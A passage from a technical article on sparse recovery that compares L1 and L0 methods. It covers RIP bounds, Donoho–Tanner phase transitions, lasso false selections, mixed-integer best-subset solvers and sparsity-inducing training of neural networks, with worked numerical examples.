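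| L1 recovers one given vector with probability 99% | about 750 |
| L1 recovers every 50-sparse vector (Rudelson and Vershynin) | 3,977 |
| The same, proved through coherence, with the best conceivable matrix | more than 4,950 |
| The same, proved through the RIP | about 11,000 |

The last figure combines Cai and Zhang's condition with a standard bound on how far a Gaussian matrix can stretch or shrink a vector, added up over all supports of size 100. It is larger than the number of unknowns, so the RIP argument gives no useful guarantee at this size. With a million unknowns and the same 50 non-zero entries, the same calculation gives about 18,000 measurements, less than 2% of the number of unknowns.

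### The phase transition

Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, ran nearly three million simulations to test how many measurements L1 needs in practice. In each trial they drew a random matrix A and a vector x with k non-zero entries at random positions, computed y = Ax, and solved basis pursuit. They counted a trial as a success if the solution matched x to six digits. In the largest experiments n was 1,600, and m ranged from 160 to 1,440. For each m they ran 200 trials at each value of k they tried, to find where the success rate fell from 95% to 5%.

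The change from success to failure is abrupt. With half as many measurements as unknowns, L1 nearly always succeeds if k is a little below 0.385m (19% of the unknowns) and nearly always fails if k is a little above it. With a tenth as many measurements as unknowns, the boundary falls to about 0.19m, or 2% of the unknowns. The width of the transition, measured in k/m, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

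Donoho and Tanner explain the boundary through the geometry of the L1 norm. The vectors with an L1 norm of 1 form the surface of a many-dimensional octahedron, and each combination of support and signs corresponds to one of its faces. Multiplying by A projects the octahedron into m dimensions. L1 recovers the vectors on a face if and only if that face is still on the outside of the projected shape, so the success rate is the fraction of faces that stay on the outside. In the five-column example, the 2-sparse vectors correspond to 40 edges, and 38 of them stay on the outside. They had proved that, for Gaussian matrices, this fraction tends to 1 on one side of the boundary and to 0 on the other as n grows.

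Donoho and Tanner found almost the same boundary for other matrices that the theorem does not cover, such as matrices of random zeros and ones and randomly chosen rows of a Fourier-type matrix. Their statistical tests found small differences from the Gaussian case, which shrank as n increased. The agreement can't extend to every matrix, since a matrix of all ones measures the same sum m times and recovers almost nothing.

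*Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) gives a more general explanation. The descent cone at x contains every direction in which a small step from x does not increase the L1 norm. Basis pursuit recovers x if and only if no non-zero null vector of A lies in this cone. If A is Gaussian, its null space is a random subspace of dimension n − m, so the probability of recovery is the probability that such a subspace meets the cone only at zero.

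For two subspaces in general position, the answer depends only on their dimensions. Two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share a line, because 2 + 2 is more than 3, whereas a plane and a line usually meet only at the origin. Amelunxen and colleagues proved that a cone behaves in nearly the same way if we give it a suitable dimension D. This statistical dimension is the average squared length of a standard normal vector after projection onto the cone. The null space probably hits the cone if (n − m) + D is greater than n, which means that L1 probably fails when m is less than D and succeeds when m is greater. More precisely, for any η between 0 and 1,

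- L1 succeeds with probability at most η if m ≤ D − a√n;
- L1 succeeds with probability at least 1 − η if m ≥ D + a√n,

where a = √(8 ln(4/η)). The theorem holds for finite n and for any convex function in place of the L1 norm, and it proves failure below the boundary as well as success above it.

For 50 non-zero entries among 10,000, their formula puts D between 326 and 354, or about seven measurements per non-zero entry. The error margin a√n is much wider than that range, at 692 for η = 1%, so the theorem guarantees success only from about 1,046 measurements. Using 354 in the probability bound of Chandrasekaran and colleagues lowers this to about 480 measurements for a 99% chance of success.

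Dossal, Peyré and Fadili warn that random trials tend to miss the vectors that are hardest to recover, and use a greedy algorithm to construct such vectors. An engineer who needs to recover every image correctly therefore can't rely on the phase transition alone.

### Noise and small entries

Real measurements contain errors, and real signals are seldom exactly sparse. Suppose y = Ax + e, where the noise e has length at most ε. Requiring Az = y exactly would force the solution z to fit the noise, so the engineer instead minimises ‖z‖₁ subject to ‖Az − y‖₂ ≤ ε. If δ₂ₖ is below the threshold, the solution x̂ satisfies

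‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C₁ε + C₀‖x − xₖ‖₁/√k,

where xₖ keeps the k largest entries of x and sets the rest to zero. Candès proved a result of this form for δ₂ₖ < 0.414, and Cai and Zhang extended it to δ₂ₖ < 0.707.

The term C₁ε bounds the error from noise. It is proportional to ε and disappears when there is no noise. The term C₀‖x − xₖ‖₁/√k bounds the error from the entries of x outside the k largest. It is zero if x is k-sparse, so when there is also no noise, the theorem gives exact recovery.

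The constants depend on how well A preserves lengths. Cai and Zhang's formulas give C₁ = 4.3 and C₀ = 3.4 when δ₂ₖ is 0.2, but 23.6 and 13.3 when it is 0.6. Both grow without limit as δ₂ₖ approaches 0.707.

Many tiny entries can make the second term large. Suppose x has 50 large entries and 9,950 entries of 0.001. The small entries form a vector of length 0.1, but their absolute values sum to 9.95, and dividing that by √50 gives 1.4. With C₀ = 3.4, the bound on the error is 4.8, nearly fifty times the length of the part the sparse approximation omits. If the entries fall off quickly, as wavelet coefficients of photographs do, the term is much smaller.

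The engineer also needs an upper limit on the noise. If each measurement has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the length of e is usually close to σ√m. Cai and Zhang use the limit σ√(m + 2√(m log m)). For 750 measurements, this limit is about 30σ, and the typical length is about 27σ. A limit that is too high still gives a valid guarantee, but with a larger error bound.

### Checking a particular matrix

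The theorems on random matrices give the probability that a matrix will have the RIP before it is drawn. Checking the matrix afterwards is much harder. For 10,000 columns and k = 50, the definition of δ₂ₖ involves about 10²⁴² sets of 100 columns. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the constant is NP-hard, as is checking the null space property. Even deciding whether a matrix satisfies the RIP with a given constant between 0 and 1 is NP-hard.

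Some weaker conditions, such as coherence, are easier to check. *On Verifiable Sufficient Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery via ℓ1 Minimization* (2008) develops others, partly because the RIP is hard to verify. If a matrix passes such a test, L1 will recover all sufficiently sparse vectors, but L1 may still work if the matrix fails.

### Designed matrices and given matrices

The designer of a measuring device can often choose A, though the hardware may limit the choice. A medical scanner, for example, measures Fourier coefficients and cannot apply an arbitrary Gaussian matrix, but the designer can still choose the frequencies at random. *Learning the Mathematical Property for Designing Low Mutual Coherence Binary Sensing Matrices* (2026) applies machine learning to matrix design.

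The estate agent has no such choice. Floor area and number of bedrooms had a correlation of 0.85 in the earlier example, so δ₂ is at least 0.85 after standardising the columns and scaling them to length 1. This is above 0.707, so the RIP condition fails even for models with a single attribute. The k log(n/k) count applies when each new row is an independent random measurement of the unknowns, so it can't be used to work out how many sales the agent needs.

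Researchers also can't choose the matrix when they study a trained neural network. If we model the network's internal activity as a sum of a few feature directions, those directions are the columns of A, and training determines how much they overlap. They may resemble random directions, but a researcher has to examine the network to find out.

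## When L1 selects the wrong variables, and the alternatives

When attributes are correlated, as in the estate agent's data, the lasso can keep selecting irrelevant ones no matter how many sales the agent records. They may make the predicted prices only slightly less accurate, but each is an error if the agent wants to know which attributes buyers pay for.

### The irrepresentable condition

Suppose floor area and the quality of local schools both raise house prices and are uncorrelated. The annual property-tax bill has no effect of its own, but its correlation with each of the other two is 0.6. Call the three columns a₁, a₂ and a₃, standardised and scaled to length 1, and let y = 2a₁ + 2a₂ with no noise.

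If the lasso selected only the two true columns, it would shrink both coefficients from 2 to 2 − λ and leave a residual of λa₁ + λa₂. The inner product of this residual with a₃ is 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. A lasso coefficient can be zero only if its column's inner product with the residual is at most λ, so the tax bill has to enter the model. Lowering λ does not help, because both sides of the comparison fall together. For λ below 1.4 the solution is

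x = (2 − 1.43λ, 2 − 1.43λ, 0.71λ),

and for λ between 1.4 and 2.4 the tax bill is the only variable selected. Its coefficient returns to zero only at λ = 0, where the penalty has disappeared.

More data would not help here, because it reduces noise and this example has none. With noise and a very large sample, some λ gives the right selection about half the time, when chance lowers the tax bill's match with the residual, but the agent cannot tell whether a given sample is one of those cases. If better schools lowered prices instead, the residual would be λa₁ − λa₂, the two contributions would cancel, and the lasso could leave the tax bill out.

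The general rule comes from Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. Let S be the true support, A_S the matching columns and s the signs of their coefficients. The irrepresentable condition is that every column aⱼ outside S satisfies

|aⱼᵀA_S(A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹s| < 1.

The left side is the sum of the coefficients from regressing the irrelevant column on the true ones, each multiplied by the sign of its true column's effect on y. Fuchs's test for basis pursuit uses the same sum. With exact data, passing the test is sufficient for recovery but not necessary, and basis pursuit would still recover (2, 2, 0) here because the three columns are linearly independent. For the lasso on noisy data, the condition is almost necessary as well. Zhao and Yu proved that if every sum stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the lasso with a suitable λ selects the right variables and signs with a probability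 that approaches 1 as the sample grows. If the condition keeps failing, no choice of λ achieves this, even one based on the data.

An analyst can't check the condition directly, because it depends on which variables are relevant and on the signs of their coefficients, which are unknown. It always holds if all correlations are below the coherence bound, 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.11 for five relevant variables. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices to see how often it holds otherwise. With 32 variables, the condition held in 83% of the matrices when four variables were relevant, 22% when eight were, and 1.3% when sixteen were. With 256 variables, of which 64 were relevant, it never held in 1,000 draws.

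### False discoveries without correlation

The lasso can select the wrong variables even when predictors are independent and effects are strong. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent predictors, with noise of standard deviation 1. Of these predictors, 200 had a coefficient of 4 and the rest had a coefficient of zero. In this setting, the 200 largest ordinary least squares coefficients almost certainly belong to the 200 true predictors. As λ fell from a high value, the lasso selected on average only about 32 true predictors before the first false one. By the time it had selected all 200, 15% of its selections were false.

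The cause is the same as in the property-tax example, but spread over many variables. When the lasso has selected all 200 true predictors, the residual contains λw, where w = A_S(A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹s. If the columns have length 1, w has length about 15.8. The inner product of w with an independent column in 1,010 dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation 15.8/√1010, or about 0.50. This inner product exceeds 1 in absolute value, breaking the irrepresentable condition, about 4.4% of the time. Among 800 irrelevant columns, that makes roughly 35 false selections, or 15% of the 235 variables selected. This rough calculation agrees with the simulation even though it ignores the noise. Su and colleagues call the effects left in the residual "shrinkage noise".

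They also proved that, in large problems where the true predictors are a fixed fraction of all predictors, when L1 finds a given fraction of the true ones, at least a certain fraction of its selections must be false. No choice of λ avoids this minimum, however strong the effects and even without noise. The L0 penalty has no such limit. If all the true coefficients are equal and there are more observations than true predictors, a suitable L0 penalty finds every true predictor, and the fraction of its selections that are false tends to zero as the effects grow stronger.

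Other theorems guarantee that the lasso selects exactly the right variables when the k true predictors are a vanishing fraction of the n candidates, given about 2k ln n observations. Su and colleagues tested a case near that threshold, with 250 observations, 1,000 candidates and 18 strong effects. By the time the lasso had found all 18, an average of 13.4% of its selections were false. Without noise, the average fell to 1.7%, and the selection was perfect in 75% of trials.

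### The price of polynomial time in prediction

Wrong variables need not mean bad predictions, since the tax bill carries some of the same information as floor area and schools. But correlated columns can harm prediction too, as Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014), in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*, show. They measure the average squared difference between the fitted values and the true values of Ax, over the m observations. If the noise has variance σ² and the true x is k-sparse, the best k-sparse least-squares fit has an error of at most a constant times

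σ²k log n / m,

whatever the matrix. For the lasso cut down to its k largest entries, the proved bound is larger by a factor of 1/γ². The restricted eigenvalue γ is the smallest value of ‖Av‖₂²/(m‖v‖₂²) over all vectors v with at least a quarter of their L1 norm on some k positions. It is zero if A contains the same column twice, although a duplicate makes no difference to how well a sparse model can predict.

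Zhang and colleagues showed that the extra factor reflects a limit on polynomial-time methods, rather than a weakness of the proof or of the lasso. They constructed matrices for which every polynomial-time method that returns a k-sparse vector has an error at least as large as the lasso's bound, apart from constants and an arbitrarily small power of k. For γ = 0.01, the extra factor is 10,000. The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. P/poly is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with the help of a short hint that depends only on the input's length. The theorem also covers only methods that return at most k non-zero entries, so a fast method might still predict well by using more variables than the true model contains, though that is little help to an analyst who wants a short list.

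### Changing the penalty

False selections follow from shrinkage, so several alternatives keep a penalty but apply less of it to large coefficients. The adaptive lasso gives each coefficient its own weight and minimises

½‖y − Ax‖₂² + λ(w₁|x₁| + … + wₙ|xₙ|), with wᵢ = 1/|x̂ᵢ|,

where x̂ is an earlier estimate. In the property-tax example with λ = 0.5, the ordinary lasso gives (1.29, 1.29, 0.36). The weights for the second fit are then 0.78, 0.78 and 2.8. If the second fit uses only the true columns, the tax bill's inner product with the residual is 0.93λ, well below the 2.8λ it would need to enter. The result is (1.61, 1.61, 0), which has the right support and less shrinkage.

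Reweighted L1 repeats this step, with weights wᵢ = 1/(|xᵢ| + ε) computed from the latest solution. The small constant ε keeps the weight on a zero coefficient large but finite, so the coefficient can become nonzero again. Reweighting can still fail when the first solution is wrong. For the five-column matrix, basis pursuit returned (0, 4, 4, 4, 0) when the true vector was (−11, 0, 0, 0, 13). Reweighting then penalises the first and fifth entries more heavily than the others, and the next round returns the same wrong vector.

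Two other penalties build the reduction into their shape. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) replaces λ|x| with

λ|x| − x²/(2b) for |x| up to bλ, and the constant bλ²/2 beyond that.

The slope of the minimax concave penalty (MCP) starts at λ, as for L1, and falls steadily to zero at bλ, so coefficients larger than bλ are not shrunk. The smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD) keeps a slope of λ until |x| = λ, then has slope (bλ − |x|)/(b − 1) until it reaches zero at bλ. With λ = 0.5 and b = 3, both penalties are flat at the true coefficients of 2 in the property-tax example. The correct answer (2, 2, 0) leaves no residual for the tax bill to fit, and is a local minimum.

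The elastic net changes something else. It adds a squared L2 penalty to the lasso and minimises

½‖y − Ax‖₂² + λ₁‖x‖₁ + λ₂‖x‖₂².

If two columns are identical, the lasso objective is the same no matter how a coefficient is divided between them, whereas the elastic net divides it equally. The elastic net's solution is therefore unique, and it is more stable when variables come in correlated groups, but it keeps the whole group and shrinks coefficients more than the lasso does. In the property-tax example, no combination of λ₁ and λ₂ selects just the two true variables.

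For the earlier example with orthogonal columns, where z = (3, 1.2, 0.4) and λ = 1, the results are:

| Penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| Lasso | (2, 0.2, 0) |
| Elastic net, λ₂ = ½ | (1, 0.1, 0) |
| Adaptive lasso, weights 1/\|zᵢ\| | (2.67, 0.37, 0) |
| SCAD, b = 3 | (3, 0.2, 0) |
| MCP, b = 3 | (3, 0.3, 0) |
| Hard thresholding at 1 | (3, 1.2, 0) |

MCP and SCAD give up convexity to reduce shrinkage in this way, so an algorithm may stop at a local minimum with no indication of how far it is from the best solution. Ouyang and Yates (2024) point out in *On the hardness of the L1-L2 regularization problem* that many such penalties are NP-hard to minimise. Their proof is for ‖x‖₁ − ‖x‖₂, which is zero when x has at most one non-zero entry. It starts from the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number gets a pair of unknowns that add up to 1, and the penalty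 is lowest when every pair is (1, 0) or (0, 1), which assigns each number to one group. A penalty close enough to the L0 count to find such solutions shares some of the difficulty of minimising the count itself.

### Keeping the count

Greedy methods work with the number of non-zero entries directly, but consider only one change at a time. Forward stepwise selection differs from orthogonal matching pursuit only in how it picks the next column. If r is the current residual, it picks the column aⱼ with the largest value of

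|aⱼᵀr| / ‖aⱼ^⊥‖₂,

where aⱼ^⊥ is the part of aⱼ that the chosen columns can't reproduce. This is the column that lowers the squared error most. In the property-tax example, the first choice is the tax bill, whose inner product with y is 2.4 against 2 for each true variable. After two steps the model contains the tax bill and one true variable. The third step adds the other true variable, and the tax bill's coefficient falls to zero, but with noisy data it would be merely small.

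Iterative hard thresholding changes one step of ISTA. In each round it computes

x ← H_k(x + ηAᵀ(y − Ax)),

where H_k keeps the k largest entries in absolute value and sets the others to zero. In the earlier ISTA example, with two overlapping columns and a true x of (2, 0), hard thresholding with k = 1 and η = 0.5 goes through (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (1.75, 0) towards (2, 0), with none of the lasso's final shrinkage. In the property-tax example with k = 2, however, it settles at (0.875, 0, 1.875) or its mirror image. The missing true variable always returns with an entry smaller than the two already selected, so H_k removes it again.

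A method that guarantees the best k-sparse fit has to rule out every other support, though not necessarily one by one. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, write the problem with a switch zᵢ for each variable:

minimise ½‖y − Ax‖₂² subject to −Mzᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Mzᵢ, z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ k, and every zᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

A switch of 0 forces its coefficient to zero. The constant M must be at least as large as any coefficient in the best solution, since a smaller value would exclude that solution. Problems that mix whole-number and continuous unknowns in this way are called mixed-integer programmes, and solvers attack them by branch and bound:

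1. Let the switches take any value from 0 to 1. The problem becomes convex, and its minimum is a lower bound on the error of every k-sparse model.
2. Find a good k-sparse model by any quick method. Its error is an upper bound on the best possible.
3. Choose a variable and split the problem into two branches, one with its switch at 0 and one with it at 1. Compute a new lower bound for each.
4. Discard any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best model found so far, and split the others again.

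If a known model has an error of 5 and the lower bound for a branch is 6, the solver can discard every support in that branch without evaluating them. When no branches remain, the best model found is optimal. If the solver stops early, the gap between the two bounds limits how much better any other model could be. The relaxed problem in step 1 is related to the lasso. Bertsimas and colleagues show that its constraints reduce to |xᵢ| ≤ M and ‖x‖₁ ≤ kM, which is Tibshirani's budget plus a limit on the size of each coefficient. The L1 constraint is used here to compute a lower bound, not to choose the final model.

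Statisticians had long thought best subset selection was impractical beyond about 30 variables. Bertsimas and colleagues say it became practical because better solvers and faster computers together brought a speedup of about 200 billion times between the early 1990s and 2013. They found provably optimal models in minutes for hundreds of variables and thousands of observations. With 1,000 to 2,000 variables and only 50 to 100 observations, they found near-optimal models in minutes but needed hours to prove optimality. They started the solver from the result of a fast method much like iterative hard thresholding, and it often found the optimal model long before it proved that the model was optimal.

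### L0 against L1 on noisy data

In simulations with 500 observations, 100 variables and ten true effects, Bertsimas and colleagues found that the L0 solution gave sparser models than the lasso and usually better predictions. In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017), Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani replied that the data in these tests had unusually little noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the true values Ax divided by the variance of the noise. Even a perfect model can explain only SNR/(1 + SNR) of the variance in y. The original tests used ratios from about 2 to 10, at which a perfect model would explain 67% to 91% of the variance. Hastie and colleagues consider 20%, a ratio of 0.25, more typical of noisy observational data.

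They repeated the comparison for ratios from 0.05 to 6, choosing k or λ for each method on separate validation data. The lasso predicted better at low ratios and L0 at high ones. In the settings they show in detail, the two methods drew level at these points:

| Observations | Variables | True effects | SNR above which L0 predicts better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | about 1.22 |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | about 0.42 |
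| 50 | 1,000 | 5 | no clear advantage up to 6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | no clear advantage up to 6 |

Shrinkage helps with noisy data when it reduces random error by more than the systematic error it adds. Suppose a true coefficient of 1 is measured with noise of standard deviation 1. The plain measurement has an expected squared error of 1. Halving it gives an error of 0.25 from the bias and 0.25 from the noise, or 0.5 in total. The same shrinkage does harm when the signal is strong. If the true coefficient is 10, halving the measurement raises the expected squared error from 1 to 25.25.

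Selection makes the effect of noise worse. Among 100 irrelevant orthogonal columns, the largest measurement is typically about 2.7 by chance. A method that selects this column and keeps its full coefficient adds about 7.3 to the squared error, whereas soft thresholding by 2 leaves a coefficient of 0.7 and adds about 0.5. An L0 search picks the best-fitting of all supports, which favours columns that happen to match the noise, and it doesn't shrink their coefficients to compensate.

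The best method overall in these tests was a simple mixture, the relaxed lasso:

x = θ · (lasso solution) + (1 − θ) · (least-squares refit on the same support).

θ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen using validation data. It stays near 1 when the data are noisy, which keeps the shrinkage, and moves towards 0 when they are clean, which removes it. The relaxed lasso matched or beat the other methods in nearly every setting, and in all but the noisiest its models were as sparse as those from L0. Forward stepwise selection performed about as well as the full L0 search. It had done badly in the earlier study because Bertsimas and colleagues chose its number of variables with a formula instead of with validation data.

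The lasso was much faster than L0. With 500 observations and 100 variables, the lasso took 0.009 seconds for 100 values of λ, while L0 took about two hours for 50 values of k. Hastie and colleagues stopped the solver after three minutes for each k, and on average it proved only 17.55 of the 50 solutions optimal. With 1,000 variables, it proved fewer than two optimal. They accept that this time limit may have worsened L0's results in the larger problems. They also measured only prediction, and note that the methods could rank differently if tested on finding the true support.

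The theoretical case for L0 is clearer when the columns are orthogonal. Johnson and colleagues proved that, for any threshold the lasso uses, some L0 threshold has a prediction error at most a constant factor larger, whatever the true coefficients. They put the factor at no more than 1.8. No constant limits the lasso's error relative to L0's in the same way, because the lasso must either shrink large coefficients heavily or admit many irrelevant ones. L0 can still predict worse than the lasso on noisy data, but only by a limited amount when the columns are orthogonal.

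Johnson and colleagues also suggest a compromise that takes little computation. It uses the lasso to generate a sequence of supports, refits each by least squares, and chooses among them with an L0 penalty. In a test with 1,000 variables, four true effects and 100 observations, this method selected exactly four variables when the columns were independent. When every pair of columns had a correlation of 0.64, it predicted about as well as the best lasso model, which contained about 50 more irrelevant variables.

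### Solving larger L0 problems

L0 solvers have since become much faster. Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026), in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models*, run the bounding steps on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, also process many branches together. Both add a squared L2 penalty, and in the relaxed problem they replace xᵢ² with xᵢ²/zᵢ. This changes nothing when a switch is 1, but it raises the cost of a fractional switch, so the lower bounds are higher and the solver can discard branches sooner. Some of the certified results, including one from Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026), in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs*, are:

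| Solver | Observations | Variables | Non-zero entries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, simulated data | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 151 s |
| Liu and Lodi, simulated data with correlations of 0.9 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 31 s |
| Lucas and colleagues, simulated data | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 true | 257 s |
| Liu and Lodi, drug-discovery data | 2,300 | 89,989 | 45 | 2,198 s |

The commercial solver Gurobi made no progress on the first two problems within its time limits of two and three hours. The certificate from Lucas and colleagues allows a gap of 1% between the bounds. The last row is a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome.

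The number of variables is a poor guide to how long a problem takes to solve. In another series of logistic regressions by Liu and Lodi, each with as many observations as variables, the problem with 16,000 of each took 101 seconds, while the one with 500 of each took 4,348 seconds and 3.8 million branches. With few observations, many supports fit nearly as well as the best one, so the solver can discard few branches early. Noise has the same effect. With 3,000 observations of 30,000 variables, Lucas and colleagues needed 57 seconds at an SNR of 3 and 217 seconds at 1, and at 0.5 they had no certificate of optimality after four hours. They used the known true support to set the penalties in their simulations, and at a twentieth of their chosen L0 penalty, the solver again failed to finish in four hours.

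Faster solvers may therefore not settle the dispute over noisy data, because optimality is hardest to certify on small, noisy samples. A certificate also proves only that a solution optimises the objective, and in a noisy sample the best-fitting support may not be the true one. The squared L2 penalty in the new solvers partly addresses the objection about noise, since it restores some of the shrinkage that a pure L0 search lacks. Lucas and colleagues note that earlier work found this term reduces overfitting when the SNR is low.

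## Training neural networks with few non-zero weights

The recovery theorems and the exact L0 solvers mostly concern linear models, y = Ax, in which A is known. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights. The network passes an input through a series of layers, each made of many units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative totals with zero. Training uses gradient descent to adjust the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.

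### What the linear theory no longer covers

The smallest example is a network with a single unit, whose output for an input a is

w₂ · max(0, w₁a).

The output weight w₂ multiplies max(0, w₁a), which takes the place of an entry of A. If w₁ stayed fixed, this value would be known and the lasso could fit w₂. But training also changes w₁, so the matrix changes at every step and nobody can check its coherence or null space in advance.

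The loss isn't convex either. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and both the input and the desired output are 1. The weights (2, ½) and (½, 2) both give exactly 1, so their error is zero, but the weights halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), give 1.56. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. When a loss isn't convex, a downhill search can get stuck in a poor local minimum. Adding an L1 penalty does not make the sum convex, even though the penalty itself is convex.

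The recovery theorems also require the sparse solution to be unique. In a neural network it generally isn't, because swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, gives a different list of weights with the same outputs, L0 and L1 norm. Engineers who train sparse networks therefore can't rely on these theorems, and have to judge the method by the accuracy and size of the networks it produces.

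### The L1 norm depends on scaling

Multiplying w₁ by a positive number c and dividing w₂ by c leaves the output of the single-unit network unchanged, because ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t). The L1 norm does change. These three networks all output 16a for every positive input a:

| Input weight | Output weight | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 17 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |

In general the L1 norm after rescaling is c|w₁| + |w₂|/c. Its slope in c is zero when c² = |w₂|/|w₁|, where both terms equal √|w₁w₂|, so the minimum is

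2√|w₁w₂|.

The output depends on the product w₁w₂, which acts as the strength of the unit. An L1 penalty on both weights is therefore a square-root penalty on the strength, which is the nonconvex p = ½ measure. The penalty is at least 8 for one unit of strength 16, but at least 11.3 for two identical units of strength 8, which together compute the same function. A true L1 penalty on strength would be the same in both cases. *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) proves a general version for units with many inputs and for other powers.

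The minimum of c²w₁² + w₂²/c² over c is 2|w₁w₂|, so a squared L2 penalty on the two weights acts as an L1 penalty on the unit's strength, w₁w₂.

Penalising only the input weights doesn't work. They can shrink towards zero, which makes the penalty as small as desired, while the output weight grows to compensate. When one layer has an L1 penalty, *spred* (Ziyin and Wang, 2022) recommends adding a small L2 penalty to every other layer so that training does not diverge.

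In regression, an analyst can remove the effect of units by standardising the columns once. In a network, the scales keep changing during training and affect the result. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) points out that gradient descent generally follows different paths from two starting points that differ only in these scales. The L0 count does not depend on scale in either case.

### Why gradient steps miss zero

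A plain gradient step on an L1 penalty moves a weight towards zero by a fixed amount, and when the weight is smaller than that amount, it overshoots. Take the earlier example of one weight w with error term ½(w − 0.4)² and penalty |w|, whose minimum is exactly at zero. Starting from 0.03 with a step size of 0.1, three methods give:

| Step | Plain gradient descent | Soft thresholding | Two multiplied factors |
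|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1 | −0.033 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 4 | −0.025 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.016 |

With an L1 penalty, plain gradient descent keeps moving weights back and forth across zero. Reducing the step size shrinks these jumps but still leaves the weights non-zero. Soft thresholding, the extra step in ISTA, stops weights at zero. Ziyin and Wang tried plain gradient descent on lasso problems with orthogonal columns, for which the exact solution is known, and it never reached a sparse solution.

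Engineers usually remove the small weights that remain by pruning, which means setting every weight below some threshold to zero after training. In *Deep Weight Factorization*, Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough. They trained a small image classifier with a plain L1 penalty, then pruned it as far as they could while keeping 80% accuracy. It still needed twice as many weights as a network trained with the method in the last column of the table, so a badly chosen threshold was not the only problem.

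### L1 from two multiplied weights

The spred method replaces each weight w with a product uv and adds an L2 penalty κ(u² + v²), where κ sets the strength. Since (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative, u² + v² is at least 2|uv|, with equality when |u| = |v|. The smallest possible penalty for a given w is therefore 2κ|w|, which is an L1 penalty, but the objective is now smooth, so ordinary gradient descent can minimise it.

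An L2 penalty can produce zeros here, even though its pull fades as a weight approaches zero, because the pull of the data fades too. With an error term of ½(uv − z)² and κ = λ/2, the data pull u upwards by v(z − uv) and the penalty pulls it down by λu. When u = v and both are small, the ratio of the two pulls is close to z/λ. The product therefore tends to zero if z is below λ and settles at z − λ if z is above it, which is the soft-thresholding rule. In the table, the product falls by about 12% a step and drops below one millionth within 100 steps, so an engineer can cut off the remainder at a tiny threshold. Ziyin and Wang suggest 10⁻³ for neural networks.

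Hoff proved for linear models that the factored problem has no minima beyond those of the L1 problem, and Ziyin and Wang extended this to general losses. Every local minimum of one problem corresponds to a local minimum of the other, so a network can still end at a bad minimum, but only one that the L1 problem also has. If both factors of a weight are exactly zero, their gradients are also zero and the weight can never change, so Kolb and colleagues warn against initialising any pair this way.

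In one test, Ziyin and Wang trained an image classifier with about 11 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They could remove all but about one weight in 500 while keeping accuracy above 90%. Each training step took less than 5% longer than usual.

Kolb and colleagues split each weight into more than two factors. With D factors, the penalty becomes the sum of |w|^(2/D), which is closer to the L0 count but no longer convex. The table gives the compression ratio (all weights divided by non-zero weights) that each method reached on CIFAR-10 before accuracy fell too far below that of the full network:

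| Method | Within 5 percentage points | Within 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning the smallest weights after training | 211 | 484 |
| SynFlow, which prunes before training | 210 | 721 |
| Two factors (L1) | 466 | 1,169 |
| Three factors (p = ⅔) | 573 | 1,456 |

Using more than four factors brought no further gain and made training harder. These results show that L1 can work in a deep network if the optimiser can handle the penalty. Both teams studied compression, though, and neither tested whether a person could understand the resulting sparse networks.

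### Random gates

Other methods penalise the count itself. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, multiplied each weight by a gate z between 0 and 1, much like the switches in mixed-integer programming. A gate that is simply on or off gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they made the gates random and let training adjust the odds. With typical settings, each gate works as follows:

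1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((ln u − ln(1 − u) + ln α)/β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The number α, which training adjusts, makes s likely to be near 1 when it is large and near 0 when it is small. β is fixed at, say, ½.
3. Stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 by computing 1.2s − 0.1, then replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The result is z.

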